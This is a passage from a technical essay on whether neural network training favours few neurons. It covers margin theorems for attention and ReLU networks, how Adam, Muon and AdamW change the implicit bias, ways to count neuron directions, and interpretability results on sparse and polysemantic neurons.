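Real text violates these assumptions. A word that appears in two texts breaks the near-perpendicularity condition unless it is the best token in both. In Vasudeva and colleagues' example of random data, the condition requires a dimension that grows with the square of the total number of tokens. Without such conditions, W can end up selecting a token that is more useful than its closest competitors but not the best overall. In the original paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues could prove convergence of gradient descent to the best choice only for a single training text.

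The outcome also depends on whether W is trained as one matrix or as a product of key and query matrices. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that training the two matrices separately leads to the same problem with the nuclear norm in place of |W|. The proof tracks the best solution as a limit on the weights is gradually loosened, not gradient descent itself. Both versions have solutions of rank at most n, the number of training texts, which is no real restriction on a language model. The paper also shows that a nonlinear readout, such as an MLP layer, may require attention to mix several tokens.

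*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives a result closer to observed behaviour. In language models, pairs of attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. After "Marie Curie", for example, a later "Marie" makes "Curie" likely. Gonon and colleagues reproduced this in transformers trained on random vectors, where the two heads emerged just as the loss dropped. For their theorem, they fixed the first head and the value matrix, merged the query and key matrices into a single matrix W, and made every match exact. If the squared error goes to zero and several technical conditions hold, the direction of W converges to the max-margin direction, and its size grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. In some of their experiments, the cosine similarity between W and the max-margin direction reached only 0.8 to 0.95 in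 the available time. The theorem does not cover separate query and key matrices, and they leave that case open.

### Neurons, dimensions and tokens

| Outcome | What is few | Does it stay the same across inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons | Neuron directions that represent the function | Yes |
| Low rank | Dimensions in which a head compares or copies tokens | Yes |
| Few attended tokens | Tokens from which a head reads in one text | No |

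Attending to few tokens is closer to activation sparsity than to neuron sparsity, since a head can attend to a different token in every text. It also doesn't imply that W has low rank. Suppose four tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and W is 20 times the identity matrix. Each token then attends almost entirely to copies of itself, although W has full rank. Conversely, a W of rank 1 spreads attention evenly if all tokens have the same component along the one direction that affects the attention scores.

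Attending to only one token does not mean selecting only one feature, because a token's vector can represent many properties at once, and the value and output matrices may pass on any number of them.

### Two factorizations of a rank-2 matrix

Low rank doesn't identify separate features either. Suppose a head reads only two coordinates of the residual stream, one for French text and one for plural nouns, and its query and key matrices are equal. The table shows two versions of these matrices.

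| Quantity | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First row of each matrix | (3, 0) | (1.8, 1.6) |
| Second row of each matrix | (0, 2) | (−2.4, 1.2) |
| Key-query product | 9 and 4 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | The same |
| Half the sum of squared weights | 13 | 13 |
| Score for x = (1, 0) and z = (1, 1) | 3·3 + 0·2 = 9 | 1.8·3.4 + (−2.4)·(−1.2) = 9 |

In version 1, one row compares French with French and the other compares plural with plural. In version 2, each row mixes the two properties. Both versions give the same scores on every text and reach the nuclear norm of 13, so the training loss and the weight decay penalty are the same for both. As with the residual stream, we can rotate the rows of both matrices together without changing the objective. Adam's updates do depend on the choice of rows, but that is no reason to expect one property per row.

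The singular vectors of the product avoid this ambiguity because the singular values, 9 and 4, are different, which makes the two directions unique. But singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can't match features that aren't. If the head's real features were the two directions in version 2, which are about 112 degrees apart, the singular vectors would still be the French and plural axes. The product could also be a sum of three or more comparisons in the same two dimensions. To choose between these descriptions, an auditor would need evidence from outside the matrix, such as which properties vary independently in the texts the head processes.

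## Check the optimizer and the length of training

The margin theorems for two-layer and deep ReLU networks describe gradient flow, which measures the size of a weight change by its Euclidean length. Developers train most language models with Adam or, more recently, Muon, which measure it differently. The theorems also describe a late stage of training, when the loss approaches zero, and language-model pretraining doesn't reach that stage.

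### How an optimizer measures a step

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same Euclidean length. If the gradient is 3 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the first weight moves 30 times as far. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount, and its step lowers the loss fastest among all steps whose largest entry has the same absolute value.

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small stabilizing constant. Without the averaging and the constant, Adam is sign descent. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and sets all nonzero singular values of its averaged gradient to 1. Among steps with the same largest singular value, this one descends fastest.

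*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to all steepest-descent methods of this kind. In a homogeneous network, including a deep ReLU network, any direction that the weights settle toward is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem in the optimizer's norm. For sign descent, the problem is to minimize the largest absolute weight while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

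### When only the largest weight counts

What follows is a derivation, not a published theorem. As in the two-layer theory, we can split a ReLU neuron into four copies with weights half as large without changing the function. Three common norms react differently:

| Norm of all weights | After splitting one neuron into four |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | Doubles |
| Euclidean length | Unchanged |
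| Largest weight | Halves |

With the largest-weight norm, a neuron that helps on the hardest examples can have weights as large as the maximum without increasing the norm, and its contribution allows all the weights to shrink. A neuron that contributes nothing doesn't increase the norm either, as long as its weights stay below the maximum. Minimizing this norm therefore doesn't favor switching neurons off.

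The earlier example, with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) both labelled +1, shows how this affects neuron directions. The table gives the optimum for each norm.

| Neurons available | Smallest sum of squares | Directions | Smallest possible largest weight | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.894 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.816 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.632 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.126 | 2 |

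Two active neurons are always enough to minimize the sum of squares, but every available neuron is active at the optimum for the largest-weight norm. If there are three, two of them point along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the third points along (0, 1) and contributes a little on both inputs. Minimizing the sum of squares would remove that third neuron, because the other two can replace its contribution with smaller weights.

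Although the preference for few active neurons disappears, the solution can still use few directions. In the network of 100 neurons, the best solution has 50 copies of each of two neurons. As the width grows, the number of neurons times the square of the largest weight approaches a new variation norm, which measures each neuron's input weights by their largest entry instead of their length. In the limit of infinite width, the counting argument from the two-layer theory applies again, so some optimum needs at most n directions for n training examples, which is a weak bound.

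Muon's norm penalizes additional perpendicular directions less than the Euclidean norm does. It is the largest singular value among all the weight matrices, which for a single row of output weights is the row's length. Copying a neuron leaves this norm unchanged, as with gradient descent. Adding neurons with perpendicular input weights of equal length also doesn't raise the largest singular value of the input matrix, so four such neurons can have twice the total |a||w| of one neuron at the same norm.

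### Which margin Adam maximizes

Published results on Adam seem to contradict one another, mainly because they treat the stabilizing constant and the learning rate differently. In *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) proved that Adam reaches KKT points for the Euclidean margin when the constant is positive and there is no momentum (averaging of the gradient itself). As the loss approaches zero, the gradients become tiny compared with the constant, so Adam divides every gradient by effectively the same number and behaves like gradient descent.

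Later theorems assume the constant is zero, because it is negligible for most of a practical run. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that, for linear classifiers, Adam then maximizes the margin in the largest-weight norm in polynomial time. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends this to several classes, with an error that shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t steps, compared with log log t / log t for gradient descent. Ignoring constant factors, these errors are 0.01 and 0.19 after a million steps.

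*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends the result to nonlinear homogeneous networks of order L. Its theorem requires a learning rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1) and weights whose direction converges with a positive margin. The theorem covers plain ReLU only if the gradients of the network's outputs also converge, which didn't seem to happen in two-layer tests on handwritten digits. In those tests, Adam and sign descent with momentum still reached the largest margins under the max norm (the largest absolute weight), with both ReLU and squared ReLU.

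Most practical learning rates fall more slowly than this theorem requires. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studied learning rates proportional to t^α and found two thresholds, at α = 1/L − 1 and α = 1/L − ½, where L is the network's order. The thresholds are −0.5 and 0 for a two-layer network, and −0.98 and −0.48 for a network of order 48. Between them, the largest-weight result still holds if the gradient's direction converges and no weight's share of the gradient vanishes. The second condition is hard to meet in ReLU networks, because a neuron that fires on no training example has a gradient of zero.

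Above the upper threshold, which includes a constant learning rate for any network with L greater than 2, no fixed norm describes the outcome. Gronich and Vardi proved this for deep linear networks, where they ruled out every convex penalty, including all squared norms. The cause is Adam's memory. The gradients shrink so fast that the running average of their squares mostly reflects early training, and its proportions freeze. Adam then approaches KKT points of a problem that minimizes

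Σ √ω_j θ_j²,

where ω_j is the frozen value for weight θ_j. Two runs on the same data can therefore minimize different quantities because they started from different weights.

For one ReLU layer in such a network, with the other layers held fixed, the usual rescaling of input and output weights turns this sum into an L1 penalty on neurons, weighted differently for each neuron. Some preference for few neurons may therefore survive. But the least penalized neurons are those whose weights had small gradients early in training, and these aren't necessarily the ones that give the simplest function.

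| Result for Adam | Network | Stabilizing constant | Learning rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Homogeneous, including ReLU | Positive | Constant | Euclidean |
| Fan and colleagues | Linear | Zero | Decreasing | Largest weight |
| *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* | Smooth homogeneous | Zero | Falls faster than t^(1/L − 1) | Largest weight |
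| Gronich and Vardi | Homogeneous, including ReLU | Zero | Between the thresholds | Largest weight, under a condition on the gradients |
| Gronich and Vardi | Homogeneous, including ReLU | Zero | Above the upper threshold | Weighted Euclidean, different for each run |

In practice the constant is small but positive, often 10⁻⁸, so the optimizer's behaviour can change if training runs long enough. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits, Adam at first behaved like sign descent and began to increase the Euclidean margin only once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷. Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks with and without the constant, and the margins were similar until late in training. Even then, the effect of the learning-rate schedule remained visible.

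Similarly, the theorems that give Muon a spectral margin, based on the largest singular value, assume that it sets the singular values of its update to exactly 1. Practical versions approximate this with a few steps of a polynomial formula and add a stabilizing constant. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this version selects the Euclidean margin on linearly separable data, because the update becomes proportional to the gradient once the gradient is small enough.

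The proof requires a very small step size. With the default five polynomial steps and a constant of 10⁻⁷, the bound on the step size for logistic loss without momentum is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for inputs of size 1. Removing the constant isn't enough to restore the spectral margin, because with a fixed number of polynomial steps Muon can converge to a direction that maximizes neither margin.

### AdamW sets a limit instead of a price

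AdamW shrinks each weight directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, studied it without the stabilizing constant, using the whole training set at every step. If the weights converge, they converge to a KKT point of the problem

minimize the loss subject to |θ_j| ≤ 1/λ for every weight,

where λ is the strength of weight decay. The theorem needs Adam's average of squared gradients to have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients, as the default settings do.

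With λ = 0.1, the limit on each weight is 10. The noise-driven equilibrium described in the section on normalization had a norm of 2.24 for 1,000 weights, or about 0.07 per weight. At that size the limit has no effect, and the KKT condition reduces to the gradient of the loss being zero. The network can use a thousand more neurons without penalty as long as their weights stay below 10.

This seems to conflict with the result of Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that AdamW has the same stationary points as a very weak squared penalty. The stabilizing constant, written ε, explains the difference. Without gradient noise, AdamW stops moving a weight θ when the gradient g satisfies

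|g| = ελ|θ| / (1 − λ|θ|).

For small weights, the right-hand side is nearly ελ|θ|, the gradient of that squared penalty. As |θ| approaches 1/λ, it grows without limit, which produces Xie and Li's constraint. If ε is zero, only the constraint is left.

Xie and Li tested the limit on a two-layer transformer trained on a small collection of news text, with λ set to 1 and 2. The largest weight approached 1/λ when the two averages had equal or similar memories, but exceeded it with the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999. They think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are very noisy, as they are when each step uses a small sample of the data.

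### What Adam does to neurons in small networks

Most of these papers measure margins rather than neurons. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It tracked the directions of neurons in two-layer ReLU networks with two informative inputs. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. In a network of 100 neurons trained by gradient descent, the neurons lined up along (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the boundary between the classes was straight. With Adam, they lined up along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), and the boundary was bent and closer to the best possible one.

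The two diagonal directions match the derivation above, since the two weights have equal size in each. But Vasudeva and colleagues don't prove anything about margins late in training. In their proofs, they fix the output weights, assume unlimited data and use a linear loss, which gives easy and hard examples the same influence. They also analyse sign descent instead of Adam for these clusters. Their experiments with logistic loss and finite data gave similar boundaries.

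Adam therefore used more directions than gradient descent here, but still only three for 100 neurons. In another test, each training image of a digit had a coloured patch that also revealed its class, and the colours were swapped at test time. Adam's network classified 86% of the test images correctly, compared with 66.6% for the network trained by stochastic gradient descent, so Adam's relied less on the patch. This is evidence that the optimizer affects which properties of the input a network uses, but it doesn't show that each property gets its own neuron.

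The choice of optimizer may matter most early in training. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks on labels from a sparse teacher network, using gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. Coordinate descent is tied to the sum of absolute weights, and keeping that sum small favours a narrow network. More of its runs predicted new data well. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent after the network had classified every training example correctly gave only a small part of this benefit. The margin theorems apply from about that point, so they leave much of the benefit unexplained.

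### Why pretraining stays outside the margin regime

A language model learns to predict the next token, and the same context can have several continuations. Suppose a context occurs four times in the training data, followed three times by "doctor" and once by "lawyer". No model, however wide, can rank the right token first all four times, so none can meet the requirement that every example be classified correctly. The lowest average loss a model can reach on these four examples is 0.56, which it gets by assigning "doctor" a probability of ¾ and "lawyer" a probability of ¼.

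*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) works out what remains of the margin theory in this case. The paper studies training only the output matrix, with a fixed vector for each context, and assumes that the vectors allow the loss to approach its floor. One part of the weights then converges to finite values that reproduce the observed frequencies, so the score of "doctor" ends up log 3, or about 1.10, above that of "lawyer". The other part grows without limit and maximizes a margin between the tokens that do follow each context and those that never do. This margin problem concerns the output matrix, not the neurons in the MLP layers.

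Because long contexts rarely repeat word for word, a large enough model could in principle memorize the continuation of each one and bring the training loss close to zero. But developers usually train a model on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, which leaves little opportunity to memorize it. On text the model hasn't seen, its expected loss can't fall below the uncertainty in the text itself.

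Language models finish training far from the point where the theorems apply. The GPT-2 models of Kosson and colleagues ended at a loss of about 3.18, or a typical probability of 4% for the correct token. The theorem of Tsilivis and colleagues applies once the exponential loss, summed over all examples, is below 1. For a trillion examples, the average loss per example would have to be below 10⁻¹². Any preference for few neurons in a pretrained model must therefore come from early training or from weight decay, and weight decay is only weakly connected to the number of neurons in networks with normalization.

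### Where the regime could apply

Small classification tasks can reach the regime. Gronich and Vardi trained their networks on 1,024 images until the loss was 10⁻²⁰, and the margins differed between schedules as predicted.

Fine-tuning on a small data set is a more interesting candidate, because developers may repeat the same examples many times. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning pairs each context with a single target token, as in ordinary classification. The cross-entropy loss then keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of the target token and the other tokens. This argument concerns the loss function and does not include measurements of margins or neurons in a fine-tuned model.

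Even when fine-tuning reaches a very small loss, the pretrained weights would probably still largely determine the neuron directions. In a homogeneous network of order 48, lowering the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ requires outputs about five times as large. Scaling up all the weights by 3.4% is enough, so fine-tuning can reach a tiny loss without changing the directions of the neurons. One could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on a small data set until the loss falls below 10⁻⁷ and counting the neuron directions in each MLP layer before and after.

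## Measure how many neurons a trained model uses and what they respond to

The tests proposed above for normalization and fine-tuning depend on counting the neuron directions in an MLP layer. Most published studies of trained models count something else, such as the neurons that fire on one token or those that matter for one task. Those numbers are easier to judge once we know what a direct test of the two-layer prediction would involve.

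### A procedure for counting neuron directions

For one MLP layer of a trained model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the neurons by importance. Replace each neuron's value with its average over a large sample of text and record how much the loss rises.
2. Find the smallest set that keeps performance. Hold all but the top-ranked neurons at their averages, and enlarge the set until the loss on new text is within, say, 1% of the original.
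3. Group the neurons in this set whose input weights point in nearly the same direction, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Replace each group with one neuron and check that the loss stays within the limit.
4. Compare both counts with randomized baselines: randomly chosen neurons for step 2 and random directions for step 3.
5. Repeat all of this for several widths and strengths of weight decay, with models trained to the same loss.

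The ranking gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set. Two neurons that cancel each other both look important when we remove them one at a time, although removing both would change nothing. Finding the smallest set may take a separate optimization, as it did for Shenouda and colleagues.

Merging ReLU neurons is exact when their input weights point in the same direction. The merged neuron's output vector is the sum of the old output vectors, each multiplied by the length of that neuron's input weights. Exact merging is more restricted in gated layers such as SwiGLU, where the neurons' input vectors inside SiLU must be identical and their other input vectors must be parallel.

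The random directions have to lie in the same subspace as the trained weights, because otherwise we could mistake low rank for neuron sparsity. Among 14,336 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the most similar pair has a cosine of only about 0.1, but if the directions all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, about 400 pairs have a cosine above 0.95 by chance.

### Which results would support the prediction

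Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 600 directions. If layers of 2,000 and 4,000 neurons need 640 and 650, nearly all the added neurons are copies or idle, as the two-layer theory predicts. If they need 1,200 and 2,400, the model uses the added neurons as much as the original ones.

| Measurement | Supports the prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions as width grows | Level off | Grow in proportion to width |
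| Directions as weight decay rises | Fall, compared with a control at the same effective learning rate | Stay the same as in the control |
| Directions compared with the random baseline | Far fewer | About as many |
| Loss after merging each group | Unchanged | Rises |

An unfavourable result would count against extending the theory to large models, but it wouldn't refute the theorem. The theorem's limit is about one neuron per training example, which is far above the width of a language model's layers. A favourable result in the first row wouldn't show that weight decay is the cause, so the second row uses the control runs proposed in the section on normalization. All the models need to share one activation function, because Abedsoltan and colleagues found far fewer neurons in use with GELU than with ReLU.

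### Few neurons fire on any one token

Activation sparsity is much easier to measure, and it is very common in transformers with ReLU. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied the language model T5-Base and the image classifier ViT-B16, which both have 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. On average, 3.0% of the neuron values were nonzero in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B16, or about 92 and 194 neurons per layer. In randomly initialized networks, about half are nonzero.

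Different neurons fire on different tokens, so these figures don't show neuron sparsity. When Li and colleagues ran a trained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens, every neuron in the first layer fired at least once. About 93.5% fired on fewer than one token in ten, but 99% fired on more than one in a hundred. The layer therefore resembles network P from the first section, which has activation sparsity but needs all its neurons. Li and colleagues didn't compare the neurons' directions, so some of the layer's 3,072 neurons could still be near-copies of each other.

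In wider versions of T5, more neurons fired on each token, but they made up a smaller percentage of the total.

Activation sparsity also doesn't show that a model has separable features. Li and colleagues replaced all the labels in a set of 14 million images with random ones, and still fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer fired. Sparsity also arose with images made of random pixels, even when each image came with a random label and the model never saw the same pair twice. Such data contain no regularity that links images to labels, so the sparsity can't come from useful features the model has separated. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process causes it, since in a simplified model the first gradient steps push neuron values down.

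A low firing rate also doesn't show what a neuron responds to. If a neuron fires on 3% of those 409,600 tokens, that is about 12,000 tokens, which may all share one property or fall into several unrelated groups.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) changed the number of neurons in use without changing activation sparsity. They trained gated models with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer. Some runs had an L1 penalty on the neurons' values, whereas the theory's penalty is on weights.

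| Training | Neurons active per token | Neurons that never fire | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | None | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | Not given | 46.4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 29 | Over 30% | 46.2% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, reviving dead neurons | 29 | Almost none | 46.6% |

In the last run, Cetin and colleagues partly reset the weights of any neuron that had stopped firing. This brought well over a thousand neurons per layer back into use, while the number active on each token stayed at 29 and accuracy hardly changed. Models of similar quality can therefore use different numbers of neurons, which matches the two-layer result that a sparse solution may be one of many equally good ones.

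### Gated and smooth activations

Most current language models have no activations of exactly zero to count. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU layers. These layers use the SiLU activation, which turns −2 into −0.24, where ReLU would give 0.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured the largest share of neuron values that could be set to zero while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy. For each token, they kept the largest values and set the rest to zero. The table gives this share for several pretrained models, averaged over tasks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

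| Model | Neurons per layer | Share removed | Neurons left per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10,240 | 59% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 15,360 | 69% | 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 6,900 |

Larger Gemma models tolerate the removal of a larger share of their neurons, but the number left still grows, as it did in T5. It grows by a factor of 1.6 while the width triples. This doesn't establish the levelling off that the two-layer theory predicts, because the figures are for single tokens and the models also differ in depth. The removable share also varies considerably between tasks, so the neurons that are enough for one benchmark may not be enough for another.

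Researchers can also build exact zeros back in. *Spark Transformer* (2025) does this by keeping only a fixed number of the largest values. Because the designers choose the level of sparsity, it isn't evidence of what ordinary training favours.

### What neurons and dictionary entries respond to

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, from the values of only a few neurons. If a classifier works with one neuron, that neuron carries information about the property, although it may respond to other things too. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be monosemantic, or dedicated to a single property of the context. In early layers, many properties could be detected only from combinations of polysemantic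 neurons, which also responded to other properties.

Researchers at Anthropic responded to the second kind by replacing neurons with directions learned by sparse autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 directions, and found these directions much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) analysed the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token.

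The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so neither result counts the features in a model. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active. The autoencoder's training objective penalizes active entries, which partly explains why so few are active on each token. These studies are evidence that many interpretable directions exist. They don't show that the model uses few neurons, and the 2023 dictionary had eight times as many entries as the layer had neurons.

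Inspecting neurons one by one can also miss much of a pattern that is clear in the layer as a whole. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) examines small gated transformers trained on tasks such as modular addition, which networks can solve by representing numbers as waves. Single neurons averaged 0.17 on a measure of how strongly a response concentrates on particular frequencies, while the direction in which the neurons' joint activity varied most reached 0.48.

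### Circuits made of neurons

Recent work has nevertheless made single neurons look more useful. A circuit is a set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers had largely built circuits from dictionary entries because they considered neurons uninterpretable, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons work about as well for this purpose.

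The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested a circuit made of the top-ranked neurons on 40 other pairs. The score was the difference between the model's outputs for the correct and the incorrect verb form. With a circuit of about 200 neurons, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value preserved nearly all of the score, and holding the circuit itself at its average value removed nearly all of it.

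Arora and colleagues made two choices that kept the circuits this small. They used each neuron's value before the output matrix mixes it with the others, which cut the circuit size by a factor of about 100 compared with using the MLP layer's output. They also ranked neurons with a better gradient method, which multiplies the change in a neuron's value by its estimated effect on the score and needs only one backward pass through a linearized copy of the model. Using this method for the first step of the counting procedure would take little compute.

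The model has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the total. But this is the number needed for one grammatical choice. If every task needed its own 200 neurons, about 2,300 tasks would use all of the model's neurons. The study therefore shows that a single task can depend on few neurons, but the model may still use nearly all of them across the full range of text it processes.

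In a second case, Arora and colleagues examined how closely neurons match recognizable steps in answering a question. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it had to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were meaningful, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead.

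Some of the other neurons match their groups less closely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand, and their explanation leaves out more than 200 other influential neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

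### Models trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also limited the nonzero activations to about one in four.

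They then compared sparse and ordinary models with the same pretraining loss on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switched off as many components as possible while keeping the task loss at a target level. The remaining circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in the ordinary models. The sparse circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and two neurons. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double marks.

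This is good evidence that a language model can work with neurons that have simple roles. It is also evidence that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such neurons, because the ordinary models reached the same loss with much more tangled circuits. Gao and colleagues had to impose the constraint at every step, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Even then, only some of the components were monosemantic over the whole training distribution, and on harder tasks the models still spread concepts over several components that also did other work.

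Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in MLP layers. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for where the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%.

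| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training made weights easier to explain, although most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. As the drop between the columns shows, judging a rule on the text it was based on made interpretable weights in Pythia-70m look 30 times as common as they were. Studies that describe neurons could overstate their results in the same way.

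### Estimating the penalty directly

One could also try to measure training's supposed bias toward certain solutions directly, rather than count neurons. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that a trained network minimizes its loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel. The loss gradient is known, so they choose a family of penalties and find the one whose gradient best cancels it. They report what share of the squared loss gradient the fitted penalty explains.

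The method recovered known L1 and L2 penalties in deep ReLU networks unless the penalties were very weak or very strong. It did worse with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and, according to some theories, acts like an L2 penalty. A single L2 penalty explained little of the gradient, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout didn't reproduce the original test performance.

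For the two-layer theory, the method could test whether training penalizes the sum of |a||w| over neurons rather than the sum of squared weights, but only before training has balanced the neurons. Once a neuron's output weight and its vector of input weights have the same length, |a||w| and half the sum of squares have the same gradient. For example, if the output weight is 5 and the input weights are (3, 4), both gradients are (5, 3, 4). If the output weight is 10 and the input weights are (1.5, 2), the gradient is (2.5, 6, 8) for |a||w| and (10, 1.5, 2) for half the sum of squares.

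The method could instead measure how close a classifier is to a KKT point of the ordinary margin problem. Near such a point, late in training with the exponential loss, the loss gradient points almost exactly opposite to the weights, so fitting an L2 penalty to the gradient should explain nearly all of it. The same fit would explain nothing for scale-invariant weights, however strong the weight decay, because their gradient is perpendicular to them. Fitting each layer separately would show which parts of a network behave as the margin theorems describe. Even a perfect fit wouldn't replace the counting procedure, because a KKT point can have many more neuron directions than the optimum.

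## Explain polysemantic neurons within the theory

The many polysemantic neurons in trained language models don't necessarily count against a theory that favours few neurons, because the two-layer theory's L1 penalty can itself make a polysemantic neuron the best choice. This depends mainly on the outputs that the features require. Other polysemantic neurons have causes that the theorem doesn't cover, such as a shortage of neurons or chance in the initial weights.

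### Two features and one output

In a simple example, two features never occur together. The input is (1, 0) when the first is present and (0, 1) when the second is, and a ReLU network without biases must output 1 in both cases. Two monosemantic neurons can do this, with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and output weights of 1. Their penalty, the sum of |a||w|, is 2. A single neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight 1 gives the same outputs with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. This neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features.

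No network can do better. Let neuron k have input weights w_k1 and w_k2. The two required outputs add up to 2, so

2 = Σ a_k (ReLU(w_k1) + ReLU(w_k2)) ≤ √2 · Σ |a_k||w_k|.

The inequality holds because the sum of a vector's two entries is at most √2 times its length. Dividing by √2 shows the penalty is at least √2. It equals √2 only if every active neuron has a positive output weight and points along (1, 1). The best network may contain several copies of the shared neuron, but it contains no monosemantic neurons.

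The two monosemantic neurons can be merged here even though they fire on different examples, because each neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, rather than negative, on the other feature's input. The shared neuron still has a lower penalty than the pair if every neuron has a bias and the penalty includes it, at 0.82 compared with 1.63.

If the second feature instead requires an output of −1, one neuron is no longer enough, because all of a neuron's outputs have the sign of its output weight. The best network then has two monosemantic neurons and a penalty of 2. Outputs of different sizes can still share a neuron if they have the same sign. For example, one neuron with input weights (1, 2) can produce outputs of 1 and 2 at a penalty of 2.24, compared with 3 for two monosemantic neurons.

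The same reasoning covers any number of such features. With 1,000 features and one output, the best network needs only two neuron directions. One fires on every feature that requires a positive output, and the other on every feature that requires a negative one. The network could hardly have more neuron sparsity, but we can't tell from either neuron which feature is present.

### Several outputs

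In a layer with several outputs, a neuron with input weight vector w and output vector v adds |v||w| to the weight penalty. Suppose ten outputs all need the same neuron direction with weight 1. Ten separate copies add 10 to the penalty, while one shared neuron adds √10, or about 3.16.

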